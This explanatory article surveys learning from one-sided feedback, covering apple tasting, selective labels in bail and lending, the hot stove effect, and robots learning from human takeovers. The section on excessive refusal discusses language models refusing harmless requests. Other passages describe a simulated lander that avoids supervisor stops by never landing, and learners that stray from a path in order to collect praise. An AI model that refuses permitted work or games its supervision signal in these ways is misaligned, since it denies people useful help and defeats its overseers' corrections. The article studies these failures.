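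With 10,000 apples, $M_+ = 10$ and $M_- = 4$, the learner should taste 2% of the apples it expects to be rotten. The bound is then 410 mistakes, compared with 14 under full feedback. For a million apples, the bound is 4,010. The bound grows only about tenfold when the number of apples grows a hundredfold, so the maximum share of mistakes falls as the number of apples increases.

Raman and colleagues prove that, depending on the problem, the best achievable number of mistakes stays constant as $T$ grows, grows like $\sqrt{T}$, or grows in proportion to $T$. Suppose apples come in an unlimited number of varieties and exactly one variety is rotten. The learner can taste everything until it hits the rotten variety, which is its only mistake. Now suppose exactly one variety is good. With full feedback, the learner could reject everything until a label revealed the good variety, again making only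 one mistake. With one-sided feedback, rejecting everything reveals nothing and tasting everything is nearly always wrong, so the best compromise makes about $\sqrt{T}$ mistakes. One-sided feedback does more damage in this second case because nearly every apple is bad, which is also when caution looks most sensible.

If the list of candidate rules is finite, the number of mistakes can stay below a fixed limit, however many apples the learner sees. The learner tastes an apple whenever any surviving rule classifies it as good, so every rotten apple it tastes eliminates at least one rule. But if the list has a million rules, the learner might make nearly a million mistakes.

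When no rule is perfect, theorists count regret, the number of mistakes a learner makes beyond those of the best rule on the list. Raman and colleagues show that with one-sided feedback a learner can keep regret to at most $3\sqrt{L\,T\ln T}$, where $L$ is the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner in the ordinary game with a perfect rule. Even with full feedback, regret can reach $\sqrt{LT/8}$. So when no rule is perfect, one-sided feedback makes regret grow faster by a factor of at most $\sqrt{\ln T}$.

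Chase and Mehalel (2025) proved in *Deterministic Apple Tasting* that if a perfect rule exists, a deterministic method can learn whatever a randomized one can, so the learner doesn't have to pick its extra tastings at random.

These results hold even when an adversary chooses the order of the apples. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) instead give the learner all $n$ apples at the start and let it decide which to judge next. Choosing the order can greatly reduce mistakes. Suppose a bank's applicants repay if their credit score is above some unknown cutoff and default if it is below. If applicants arrive in the worst possible order, each new score falls in the range still in doubt, and the bank keeps making mistakes at a steady rate. A bank that can choose the order lends to the applicant with the highest score first and works down until someone defaults,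 then rejects everyone else, so it makes only one mistake.

The number of mistakes in this version either stays constant, grows no faster than $\log n$, grows roughly like $\sqrt{n}$, or grows in proportion to $n$. The puzzle with one good variety still leads to about $\sqrt{n}$ mistakes, because no ordering shows the learner which variety to try first. For problems of that difficulty, Devale and colleagues give a method that alternates between two steps. It drops every rule that calls only a few of the remaining apples good, because if such a rule is true, throwing everything away wastes only those few. It then tastes the apple that the most surviving rules call good, so that a rotten one eliminates many rules at once. The method requires choosing which case comes next, which a team working through a backlog of old cases can do but a deployed assistant can't.

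### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Courts and banks usually have years of past decisions to learn from. *The Selective Labels Problem* studies bail records, which lack outcomes for jailed defendants. Judges also see things that are not in the data, such as how a defendant behaves in court, so two defendants who look identical on file may differ in ways that affected both the decision and the outcome.

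The paper's method, called contraction, relies on some judges releasing more people than others. Suppose a court assigns cases at random. A lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, and 180 of them fail to return for trial. A strict judge releases 700 of another 1,000, and 110 fail to return. To compare a model with the strict judge, the developer takes the lenient judge's 900 releases and removes the 200 that the model rates riskiest. The outcomes of the remaining 700 are on record. If 90 of them failed to return, the model's choices led to 20 fewer failures than the strict judge's for the same number of releases.

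This method doesn't require guessing what a jailed defendant would have done. But it credits the model with all 300 detentions, although the model chose only 200. The lenient judge chose the other 100, perhaps because of something in the courtroom. The method also can't evaluate a model that would release more than 90% of defendants, because no judge released that many. *Leniency Designs* (2025), a guide to such comparisons, lists two conditions: the assignment of defendants to judges must be as good as random, and the judge may affect the outcome only through the decision. The second condition fails if lenient judges also send more reminders of the court date, because the reminders will make their defendants return more often.

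Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, call contraction heuristic and ask when the differences between judges determine the missing outcomes exactly. With two judges, their formula puts the failure rate among all defendants at

$$\frac{P(\text{released and failed} \mid \text{lenient}) - P(\text{released and failed} \mid \text{strict})}{P(\text{released} \mid \text{lenient}) - P(\text{released} \mid \text{strict})} = \frac{0.18 - 0.11}{0.90 - 0.70} = 35\%$$

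The lenient judge made 200 more releases and had 70 more failures, a rate of 35%. Applying that rate to everyone is valid only if, among defendants with the same recorded features, the gap between the judges' release rates is unrelated to risk. That is rarely plausible, since judges tend to agree on clear cases and differ on close calls. It cannot hold in this example, because the lenient judge left only 100 outcomes unknown, so the true rate lies between 18%, if all 100 defendants would have returned, and 28%, if none would. Chen and colleagues also consider the condition too strong. When it fails, they calculate the narrowest range that the data allow and train a classifier to do well across that range.

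The usual comparison is also less reliable when judges differ in skill. It assumes that a strict judge jails everyone a lenient judge would jail, plus some others. But a careless lenient judge may jail someone whom a perceptive strict judge would release, and then the 70 extra failures can no longer be attributed to 200 particular people. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024) weakens the assumption, requiring this pattern only among judges who share certain observable characteristics.

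More elaborate statistics still require assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains only a range of answers when judges act on information that isn't in the data. To get an exact answer, it has to assume that outcomes are missing at random given the recorded features, and that every kind of defendant had a real chance of release.

If no judge ever releases a certain kind of defendant, there are no outcomes to compare. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes using agreement among experts to fill such gaps. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the approach records the missing outcome as bad when decision-makers consistently reject a kind of case. This is reasonable if the experts agree because they are right, but if they share a prejudice, the model learns it as fact.

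### The hot stove effect

A system can end up with a distorted record without rejecting anything outright. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, describe the hot stove effect, named after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoids cold ones too. A learner tends to repeat what went well and avoid what went badly. It retries an option that was lucky at first and discovers that it is ordinary, but it leaves an unlucky option alone and keeps its low estimate. Experience therefore corrects overestimates but not underestimates. Denrell and March argue that this bias works against risky and novel options in particular, so people and organizations can appear to dislike risk when they have merely learned from a skewed sample.

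*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that a learner can form biased beliefs just by trying a disappointing option less often. In the paper's main example, payoffs follow a normal distribution with a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries an option twice, then ten more times if the average payoff is positive and only once more if not. It then averages all the payoffs it has seen.

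The average of the first two trials is equally likely to be positive or negative, and its expected distance from zero is 0.564. After a lucky start, those trials are 2 of 12, so the expected final average is $0.564 \times 2/12 = 0.094$. After an unlucky start, they are 2 of 3, so the expected final average is $-0.564 \times 2/3 = -0.376$. The mean of these two results is $-0.141$, so the learner underestimates the option on average, even though it uses only ordinary averages.

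In general, the learner starts with $k$ trials and then takes $h$ more if their average is above a cutoff $c$ and $l$ more if it isn't. With a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, Denrell's formula for the expected final average, rearranged as a product, is

$$\text{expected final average} = -\left(\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi k}}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{k\,c^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\right)\left(\frac{k}{k+l} - \frac{k}{k+h}\right)$$

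The first bracket measures how much early luck there is to preserve. It grows with the noise $\sigma$ and shrinks with more first trials. It also shrinks if the cutoff is far from the true mean, because nearly every learner then takes the same number of further trials. Raising $c$ from 0 to 1 in the example reduces the bias to $-0.052$.

The second bracket is the difference between the weight of the early trials after a bad start and their weight after a good one. In the example it is $2/3 - 2/12 = 1/2$. If the learner gave up completely after a bad start, $l$ would be 0, the difference would be $5/6$, and the bias would be $-0.235$.

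The bias becomes positive if a bad start brings more trials instead of fewer. Swapping the ten and the one gives $+0.141$. Companies do something similar when complaints trigger an investigation. Suppose a team checks two answers on each topic, then checks one more if they look good and ten more if they look bad. Ten more checks mostly correct an average that was low by bad luck, but one more check leaves in place most of the error from good luck, so the team overrates its system. Denrell proves that both versions of the bias occur with any payoff distribution, as long as the number of further trials always rises, or always falls, with the first average. The team could avoid the bias by using only the follow-up checks, but that would leave it with a single answer for some topics.

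A Bayesian learner takes sample size into account. It starts from a prior, which describes how good options usually are, and moves away from it only as far as the evidence justifies. For example, if the options' true means are distributed around 0 with variance 1, and each option's payoffs are distributed around its true mean with variance 5, an average of $-1$ over 3 trials gives an estimate of $-0.38$, while an average of $+1$ over 12 trials gives $+0.71$.

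The beliefs of many such learners average exactly 0, which is correct. A rational learner's belief already accounts for everything it can foresee, so it can't expect further trials to raise or lower that belief, however many it chooses to take. Yet in Denrell's simulation 57.7% of these learners ended up believing that their option was below average, when only half of the options were. The ten trials that follow a good start often overturn the first impression, but the single trial that follows a bad start seldom does. The pessimists have less evidence, so their beliefs are milder. The optimists' beliefs must lie, on average, about 1.36 times as far from 0 for the overall average to be 0.

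If a system stops taking an action entirely, its error about that action can be permanent. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano, 2020) proves this for a "greedy" learner, which retrains on the outcomes of the cases it accepted and makes no allowance for those it rejected. Suppose a tenth of a bank's applicants belong to a group that has no features in common with the rest. Loans to this group return 0.2 more than the bank's cutoff on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and the bank starts with 25 such loans. The average of 25 loans has a standard error of 0.2, so there is a 16% chance that the bank's estimate falls below the cutoff. If it does, the bank stops lending to the group, and loans to other applicants never correct the estimate. Over the next 10,000 applicants, the bank forgoes 1,000 loans that would have returned an average of 0.2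 above the cutoff.

### Does this explain excessive refusal?

Safety training teaches language models to refuse harmful requests, but models sometimes refuse harmless ones too, such as a question about how to kill a frozen program. The hot stove effect suggests that this happens because a model that doesn't answer produces no evidence that its answer would have been fine.

The comparison with bail is weaker than it looks, because a jailed defendant can't show that they would have returned for trial, whereas a user who gets a refusal can protest or rephrase the question. But people with harmful requests protest too. If 900 of 1,000 refusals are justified, and 10% of those users complain compared with 20% of the wrongly refused, only 20 of the 110 complaints are right. Developers can also write harmless questions that resemble harmful ones and train the model on good answers to them, without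 waiting for users to complain and whatever the deployed model does.

Missing feedback is a more serious problem in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own attempts. Suppose it answers a certain kind of harmless question 1% of the time, refuses the rest, and the trainer samples eight attempts at each question. In 92% of cases all eight are refusals, so there is no answer to reward. A habit of refusing could therefore persist for a long time, though something else must have created it.

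One candidate is the price that developers put on errors. If they treat a harmful answer as 100 times as bad as a needless refusal, the model does best to refuse whenever the chance of harm exceeds 1 in 101. About 99% of the requests just above that line are harmless, and the model would refuse them even with perfect feedback. Another candidate is the choice of training examples. If "kill" appears in many harmful examples and few harmless ones, the model may learn to refuse because of the word. Data is missing here too, but only because the developers didn't include it. (A coding agent may also hold back because its training penalizes bad edits and not missing ones, in which case the reward itself favors avoidance.)

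The share of harmless test questions that a model refuses doesn't show which of these causes is responsible, because any of them would raise it. If excessive refusals are already common at the end of the first safety training, before the model has learned anything from deployment, missing feedback from users can't have caused them. To test whether missing feedback within training is a cause, developers could insert some answers among the sampled attempts, leave the rewards unchanged, and see whether the model refuses fewer harmless questions. If it does, the model had been sampling too few answers to learn from. Otherwise, the rewards are a likelier cause. Reasoning alone suggests that missing feedback better explains why excessive refusal persists than how it starts.

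### Exploration and its price

The remedy for missing outcomes is exploration, which means deliberately taking some actions that current estimates advise against in order to see what happens. Tasting 2% of the doubtful apples is the simplest form, but a learner can also explore where it knows least. The method that Jiang and colleagues propose accepts a case $x$ if

$$\hat\mu(x) - c + \rho\sqrt{x^\top A^{-1} x} > 0$$

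Here $\hat\mu(x)$ is the predicted return, $c$ is the cutoff, and $A$ is a matrix that summarizes the cases with known outcomes. The square root is large for cases unlike any the learner has accepted before, and $\rho$ sets how far below the cutoff their predicted return can fall before the learner rejects them. For the group of borrowers above, the root is about 0.2 after 25 loans and 0.1 after 100. With $\rho = 2$, the bank would keep lending after 25 loans unless its estimate fell more than 0.4 below the cutoff. After 100 loans, it would stop if the estimate fell more than 0.2 below.

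The researchers tested this on several standard datasets, weighting each wrong decision by the distance between the case's expected return and the cutoff. On a bank dataset with two different cutoffs, the greedy learner's total losses were 164 and 208. Adding occasional random choices barely helped, with losses of 163 and 197, while the new method reduced them to 75 and 137. But Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier study of spam filtering in which random exploration did worse than the greedy approach. This can happen when accepted cases resemble rejected ones closely enough to correct the model without exploration, which then only adds mistakes.

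Exploring once at the start and then freezing the model also works, but more slowly. By the paper's guarantees, halving the average loss takes about eight times as many cases this way, compared with about four times as many with continued exploration. Rare kinds of cases need separate attention. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) uses apple tasting in a system that decides when to ask an expert to check a heuristic's suggestions, and that sees its errors only when it asks. Because some suggestions were far more common than others, the system ran a separate tasting scheme for each kind and, where the imbalance was large, asked more often than the original algorithm would.

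Whether a trial is worth its cost depends on how many later decisions it can improve. Suppose a bank thinks there is a 10% chance that loans to a neglected group would earn 20 each and a 90% chance that they would lose 50 each. A trial of 100 loans would settle the question at an expected cost of 4,300. If another 4,900 people will apply later, the expected gain from being able to lend to them profitably is 9,800, so the trial is worth running. With only 900 later applicants, the expected gain falls to 1,800, which is less than the trial's cost.

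According to Denrell and March, a learner that adapts slowly or remembers its failures imprecisely is less likely to abandon a good option after bad luck, but it also persists longer with options that really are poor.

The bounds for apple tasting count every mistake equally, which is wrong when acting can injure someone. If tasting a rotten apple is $C$ times as bad as throwing away a good one, the best exploration rate falls to $p = \sqrt{M_-/(CT)}$. In the example with 10,000 apples, setting $C = 100$ reduces $p$ from 2% to 0.2%. Exploration then causes up to 20 bad tastings instead of 200, while the number of good apples thrown away rises from about 200 to as many as 2,000. Because $p$ stays above zero for any finite $C$, this calculation can't produce a rule against ever causing a certain harm on purpose, so someone has to impose that rule separately.

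*Efficient Causal Decision Making with One-sided Feedback* (2025) notes that exploration can be risky or even unethical in healthcare, finance and education, and uses existing records instead. A court shouldn't release a defendant it believes is violent in order to improve a dataset, since the people who would bear the risk never agreed to it. A self-driving car shouldn't repeat a maneuver that hit a pedestrian. In such cases, either some of the system's caution goes uncorrected or its developers have to get the evidence without having the system take the action.

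Developers of language models can often still learn from a refusal by generating the answer the model would have refused to give and having a reviewer read it, without sending it to the user. They can also create a lenient judge by passing a random sample of refused requests to a more permissive version of the model, whose answers go only to reviewers. This takes reviewers' time but exposes no user to a bad answer. It is unsuitable for a few subjects, such as instructions for making a pathogen, where even an unsent answer would be dangerous if it leaked.

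A developer also learns less from reading a proposed action than from reading advice. Whether a command deletes the wrong files depends on the machine it runs on, so the developer has to run it in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system where mistakes do no damage. A sandbox can show which files the command would delete, but not how a customer would have reacted to an email the agent decided not to send.

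## What human takeovers teach a robot

A robot arm that loads dishwashers can break things while it learns, so someone usually stands by to stop it or take over. That person intervenes within seconds of the failure, much sooner than most complaints arrive. The interventions are still selective, because they depend on where the robot goes, what the person expects it to do next, and how much trouble it is to step in.

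### Demonstration, penalty or constraint

Suppose the arm has been pushing a plate against the rack for five seconds. The supervisor takes the controls, lifts the plate, turns it and hands control back.

HG-DAgger trains the policy to copy the supervisor's movements during takeovers. A robot trained only on demonstrations in which a person performs the whole task makes a small error, ends up somewhere the demonstrator never went, and makes a larger error there. Takeovers fix this by supplying examples from those places. But HG-DAgger ignores when the person chose to step in. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) point out in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* that this can leave the original mistake in place. The arm would then learn to free jammed plates without learning to avoid jamming them.

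RLIF, a method by Luo and colleagues (2024), gives the robot a reward of −1 when someone intervenes and 0 at every other step, and uses reinforcement learning to find a policy that incurs few penalties. The method also works with emergency stops.

Spencer and colleagues use takeovers to constrain the robot's estimates of how good each action is. Training forces the estimates for actions the supervisor tolerated to one side of a cutoff, and the estimates for actions that led to a takeover to the other. The robot therefore also learns from periods without a takeover, but the method treats the supervisor's inaction as approval.

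All of these methods learn only about situations the robot gets into. In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) measured how much this matters. They trained an agent to catch falling fruit, then moved it to a version of the game where some fruit was bad and had to be avoided. The agent couldn't tell good fruit from bad, so the best it could do was learn in which situations its usual move might be a serious mistake and ask for help there. A classifier learned to predict those situations from a simulated supervisor's objections.

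The classifier had an F1 score of 0.99 on situations it hadn't seen when the supervisor judged randomly chosen situations and objected to any move short of the best. (F1 penalizes both misses and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.) The score was 0.46 when the supervisor instead corrected the agent during play, because the corrections covered only the agent's own paths. With a lenient supervisor, who objected only to the worst moves, the classifier scored 0.70 from random situations and 0.52 from corrections. Demonstrations scored only 0.15 to 0.27 in the lenient case, because a good player keeps well away from bad fruit and so never shows what can go wrong near it.

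### When is it worth stepping in?

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model the decision to intervene. Their example is a household robot moving quickly toward a jar at the edge of a countertop. People are more likely to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, because more is at stake. They also have to act before they see what the robot does, so they go by what they expect it to do. In the model, a person who would take action $a$ in situation $s$ steps in with probability

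$$P(\text{step in} \mid s, a) = \Phi\big(Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \hat\pi}[Q(s,a')] - c\big)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ measures how well things turn out after action $a$, $\hat\pi$ is the person's mental model of the robot, and $c$ is the effort of intervening. The cumulative normal distribution $\Phi$ turns the net gain into a probability. A net gain of 0 gives 50%, a gain of 1 gives 84%, and a loss of 1 gives 16%.

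This affects what a trainer should infer when the person doesn't take over. Suppose a takeover would improve the outcome by 3 if the robot is about to hit the jar and by 0 if it isn't, and the trainer thinks both are equally likely. With $c = 2$, the person takes over in 84% of dangerous cases and 2% of safe ones, so seeing no takeover should lower the trainer's estimate of the chance of danger from 50% to 14%. If the controller is awkward and $c = 4$, the person takes over in only 16% of dangerous cases, and seeing no takeover should lower the estimate only to 46%.

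When a person doesn't take over, it is evidence that they didn't expect the gain to be worth the effort, which is weaker than evidence that the robot did well. Their choice also depends on what they expect the robot to do rather than what it actually does, so someone who trusts the robot too much will not step in even when it is about to make a mistake.

MILE trains two neural networks together, one for the policy and one for the person's mental model of the robot. It adjusts both until the formula reproduces the recorded takeovers and quiet stretches, and it also trains the policy to make the person's recorded actions likely. No one has to specify $Q$. The model assumes that people choose actions with probability proportional to $\exp(Q)$, which means that

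$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,a') = \ln \pi(a \mid s) - \ln \pi(a' \mid s)$$

and the policy's own probabilities can replace the unknown values. Simpler methods copy the robot's action whenever nobody objects. MILE only pushes the policy to rate the action the person expected as not much worse than the person's own, with $c$ setting the margin.

On a real robot arm that had to fit an octagonal block through a matching hole, MILE reached 80% success after four rounds of three supervised attempts each, while the imitation methods it was compared with barely improved. Ten volunteers then supervised the same task and intervened 30% to 40% of the time. MILE's formula predicted when they would step in better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds did. The paper's simulated results are weaker evidence because the simulated supervisor followed the same formula. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that the model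 is based only on the current situation, whereas a person may wait to see whether the robot recovers, and that it assumes people have an accurate picture of the robot.

### A lander that never lands

A robot that learns only to avoid interventions may do so without performing its task. Pronovost and colleagues show this with a simulated spacecraft that has to land on a marked spot. A simulated supervisor presses an emergency stop if the craft descends too quickly near the ground. A lander trained with RLIF learned to avoid these stops by staying away from the ground.

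To see why, let $\phi(s,a)$ be the probability that the supervisor intervenes when the robot takes action $a$ in situation $s$. Let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the share of its time that policy $\pi$ spends taking that action in that situation, with later steps counting for less:

$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, P(s_t = s,\ a_t = a \mid \pi)$$

where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. The policy's expected intervention rate is then

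$$\mathcal{I}(d^\pi) = \sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\,\phi(s,a)$$

If a supervisor intervenes with probability 0.8 at each step while a lander is dropping fast near the ground, and never intervenes otherwise, a lander that spends 5% of its time dropping this way has an intervention rate of 4%. A lander that touches down gently has a rate of 0, and so does one that hovers, so minimizing the rate can't favor landing over hovering. Because the rate is a weighted average, any mix of the two also has a rate of 0, such as hovering on half of all flights and landing on the rest.

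The paper puts this geometrically. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its shares of time, and all the possible points form a polytope, a solid with flat faces in many dimensions. The intervention rate is linear in the coordinates, so the points with the lowest rate make up one face of the solid, which may be as small as a corner or as large as the whole. If the supervisor objects to every action except the single best one, only the best policy remains. If the supervisor objects to one bad action in one situation, a huge number of policies remain, many of them useless. The damage depends on how much the true reward $r^*$ can vary across the lowest-rate set $\mathcal{D}_{\min}$:

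$$\sup_{d,\,d' \in \mathcal{D}_{\min}} \langle d - d',\, r^* \rangle$$

When this quantity is close to zero, all policies that minimize interventions are about equally good. Otherwise, another criterion is needed to choose among them, and Pronovost and colleagues prove that no criterion is best for every possible task. RLIF favors policies that vary their actions, a criterion unrelated to landing.

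Their own method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning or RIFT, chooses by staying close to a prior policy $\pi_0$. This is the policy the robot had before anyone intervened, often learned from demonstrations. RIFT maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Big(-\phi(s_t,a_t) - \omega\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)\big)\Big)\right]$$

The second term measures how far the new policy's action probabilities have moved from the old policy's, and $\omega$ sets how heavily that change is penalized. If $\omega$ is small, training puts avoiding interventions first, then favors whichever of the policies that avoid them equally well is closest to the old policy. A lander that tried to land but came down too fast can satisfy the supervisor by slowing down, which is a smaller change than giving up on landing.

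In theory, the best policy by this measure never has a higher intervention rate than the prior policy, and has a lower one unless the prior was already at the minimum. That guarantee doesn't cover success at the task, which Pronovost and colleagues tested in simulation. Their usual simulated supervisor intervened when an action was worse than the best one by more than a set margin. These are the shares of lunar landings that succeeded:

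| Simulated supervisor | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and accurate | 62–66% | 99% |
| Reacts 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of the steps that warrant a stop | 20% | 95% |
| Wrongly stops about 90% of good flights | 67% | 91% |
| Wrongly stops about 99% of good flights | 59% | 61% |

Missed interventions hurt RIFT less than false ones because a miss only weakens the signal, while a false intervention ends the flight, so nothing that would have come after it can be observed.

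RIFT can't supply a goal that the prior policy lacks. One prior, trained only to avoid interventions, happened to land nearly half the time, and RIFT hardly changed that success rate. RIFT did produce new behavior when it started from a better prior. With a supervisor that objected even to some speeds an expert would use, the lander came down more slowly than either the expert or the prior policy, and sometimes circled back for a second attempt.

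How the software handles an emergency stop can matter as much as the penalty. Reinforcement learning normally counts no reward after an episode ends. If the rest of a flight would have been worth 20, a stop that ends the episode makes the robot lose about 20 on top of the penalty of 1. Pronovost and colleagues set the penalty to zero and found that the lander still learned to avoid stops, and its landings suffered as a result. They fix this by scoring an interrupted step as though the flight had continued, using $-1 + \gamma V(s')$, where $V(s')$ is the estimated value of carrying on from the next situation.

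### How people actually take over

Every supervisor in the RIFT experiments was a program. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) studied eight people, all familiar with remote-controlled robots, as they supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it learned. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps. To judge those steps, the researchers trained a strong reference policy for each task and used its estimates of how promising a situation is, $V^*(s)$, and how good an action is, $Q^*(s,a)$.

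People took over after the robot's recent progress, $V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t-k})$, had flattened or turned negative. The robot's actions at the moment of takeover were about as good as its actions elsewhere, which suggests that people weren't reacting to single bad actions.

The researchers turned this into a simulated supervisor that is likely to step in when progress over the last nine steps falls below a threshold. On held-out data, it predicted 61% of the interventions, compared with 45% for a rule based on single bad actions. But only 17.5% of the interventions it predicted took place, against 11% for the other rule, so much about people's timing remains unexplained. The study's protocol may also have contributed to the result, since participants were to intervene when they judged the robot unsuccessful or its progress insufficient.

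Methods that penalize the step before a takeover have trouble with stalled progress. An arm may grip a cup badly and struggle for forty steps before the supervisor takes over. A penalty on the last few steps then falls mostly on the struggling rather than the bad grip. This resembles the test in which the simulated supervisor reacted 32 steps late and RLIF's success fell to 1%. When four people supervised six learning methods on two simulated tasks, RLIF failed to learn within the allotted time. RIFT handled late reactions well in simulation, but it wasn't among the six, so its performance with real people is unknown.

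The corrections were often poor. Depending on the participant, the human's action had a higher estimated value than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. On average, an action taken during an intervention implied a route to the goal 3.2 times as long as the best one, compared with 1.9 times for ordinary demonstrations. In 30% of the intervention segments, the robot finished further from success than it had started.

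Measuring against a reference policy may exaggerate this. A policy that learned to grasp an object from the left may undervalue a competent move toward grasping it from the right. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people often pursued a different solution from the one the robot eventually learned. Both solutions can work, but a robot that learns from a mixture of the two may still reach for the middle.

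HG-DAgger copies every intervention as if an expert had performed it. By these estimates, it would replace the robot's action with one that is no better on 30% to 48% of corrected steps. MILE can have the same problem because it also trains the policy to make the person's actions likely. The harm depends on the supervisor's skill. HG-DAgger kept up with the best methods when simulated supervisors always succeeded, but it fell behind as the supervisors became less reliable. Methods that need only an emergency stop avoid bad steering altogether, but they depend entirely on when the person stops the robot.

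Q-OIL, the method the paper is named after, treats corrections as hints about what to try. It adds a small bonus to the reward for each corrected step, imitates the corrections only lightly, and uses the task's own reward to learn which ones helped. It was the most successful method with the four human supervisors. In a test on a real two-armed robot, it put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in half of 30 attempts, while a method that combined imitation with reinforcement learning never succeeded. On a coffee-bean pouring task, Q-OIL scored 70% and the other method 30%, from ten attempts each. Unlike RLIF, RIFT and MILE, Q-OIL needs a task reward, which in these experiments came only with success.

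### The same action, praised and blamed

People also judge an action by what the learner used to do. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal as fast as possible without crossing green cells. They told each worker that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this. Bad dogs walked straight through the green, alright dogs avoided it by a needlessly long detour, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route.

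Each dog behaved in its usual way for two rounds. In the third round every dog took the detour, so all the workers judged the same first step. They rated it from −50 (severe punishment) to 50 (generous reward). The average rating was 9.8 for dogs that had been bad, −18.3 for those that had been alright and −10.8 for those that had been good.

MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that people's feedback approximates the advantage of an action, which is its value compared with what the current policy would achieve on average:

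$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Suppose the route through the green is worth 0, the detour 6 and the shortest permitted route 10. The detour then has an advantage of 6 for a dog that always walks through the green, and −4 for a dog that always takes the best route. This explains why workers praised bad dogs for taking the detour and blamed good dogs for it. It doesn't explain the scores for the alright dogs, which should have been about 0 because those dogs were already taking the detour. The workers may have grown impatient.

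An algorithm that ignores the learner's history can let praise discourage the behavior it was meant to reinforce. This happened in a demonstration on a wheeled robot using TAMER, an older algorithm that treats each piece of feedback as a measurement of a fixed reward. The trainer taught the robot to stay still near a ball by giving many rewards in quick succession, and to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer gave it one reward. Because this was smaller than the earlier bursts, TAMER lowered its estimate of the reward for staying still, and the robot drove off.

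The COACH algorithm treats a trainer's feedback as a direct estimate of the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the robot's average behavior. Praise makes the recent action more likely, blame makes it less likely, and no feedback leaves its likelihood unchanged. As a good action becomes a habit, its advantage shrinks toward zero, so the trainer can stop praising it without the robot forgetting it. COACH taught a wheeled robot five behaviors in under two minutes each, though the trainer was one of the researchers.

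Feedback of this kind goes out of date when the policy changes. Praising a dog for taking a detour around the green is useful if the dog used to walk through it. But if a developer reuses that praise to train a later version that already takes the shortest route around the green, it pushes the dog back toward the detour. Old feedback can therefore have the wrong sign even if every worker was attentive and honest.

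How often a robot succeeds also affects when people physically correct it. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to each watch a robot arm place 64 colored shapes into matching holes, and to push it toward the right hole if necessary. Without correction, the arm would have succeeded in 75% of trials for half the participants and 25% for the others. When the arm moved efficiently or made its target clear early, people corrected the competent arm sooner, with 14% to 16% of its path left, compared with 4% to 5% for the incompetent one. The researchers suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt.

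The paper also reports that people missed 11.3% of the necessary corrections with the incompetent arm and 2.8% with the competent one, but these figures don't fit its others. The incompetent arm was due to fail 48 times per person. If people missed 11.3% of those failures, then about five of some 21 uncorrected trials were failures, or a quarter, but the paper reports 4.1%. The numbers do fit if the paper accidentally swapped the two measures. Then people missed 4.1% of the incompetent arm's failures and 7.1% of the competent arm's, which reverses the published finding. The reported rates of unnecessary corrections, 9.8% for the competent arm and 2.0% for the incompetent one, may have the same problem.

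If the measures were swapped, failures made up 11.3% of the uncorrected trials with the incompetent arm and 2.8% with the competent one. An uncorrected trial would then be more likely to have succeeded with the competent arm, even though people overlooked a larger share of that arm's failures, because it failed far less often.

### Straying in order to be praised

Rewarding a learner for correcting a mistake can teach it to repeat the mistake. Suppose a trainer who wants a dog to stay on a path gives it −1 when it steps off and +2 when it comes back. Each trip off the path and back earns +1, so a learner that maximizes its total feedback will keep leaving and returning as long as the trainer keeps responding. Researchers call this pattern a positive reward cycle. MacGlashan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that these cycles often appear when an algorithm treats human feedback as a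 reward to maximize.

The trainer in this example needn't be careless. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, compared two accounts of what people expect a learner to do with feedback. In the first, people expect the learner to maximize reward, so a sensible teacher would make sure that it never gains reward by straying. In the second, people expect the learner to treat each reward or punishment as a comment on the action it just performed, and "good" is the natural comment on a return to the path. The paper's two experiments, one with isolated actions and one with dogs that learned over time, supported the second account. A later paper by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, also concluded that people use rewards and punishments to communicate rather than to reinforce.

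Making the penalty and reward equal helps only if the trainer notices every departure and return. With −2 for leaving and +2 for returning, a round trip totals 0. But if the trainer sees every return and only half the departures, a round trip averages +1. A supervisor who looks up when the robot is already in trouble and then watches it recover would unintentionally create this incentive.

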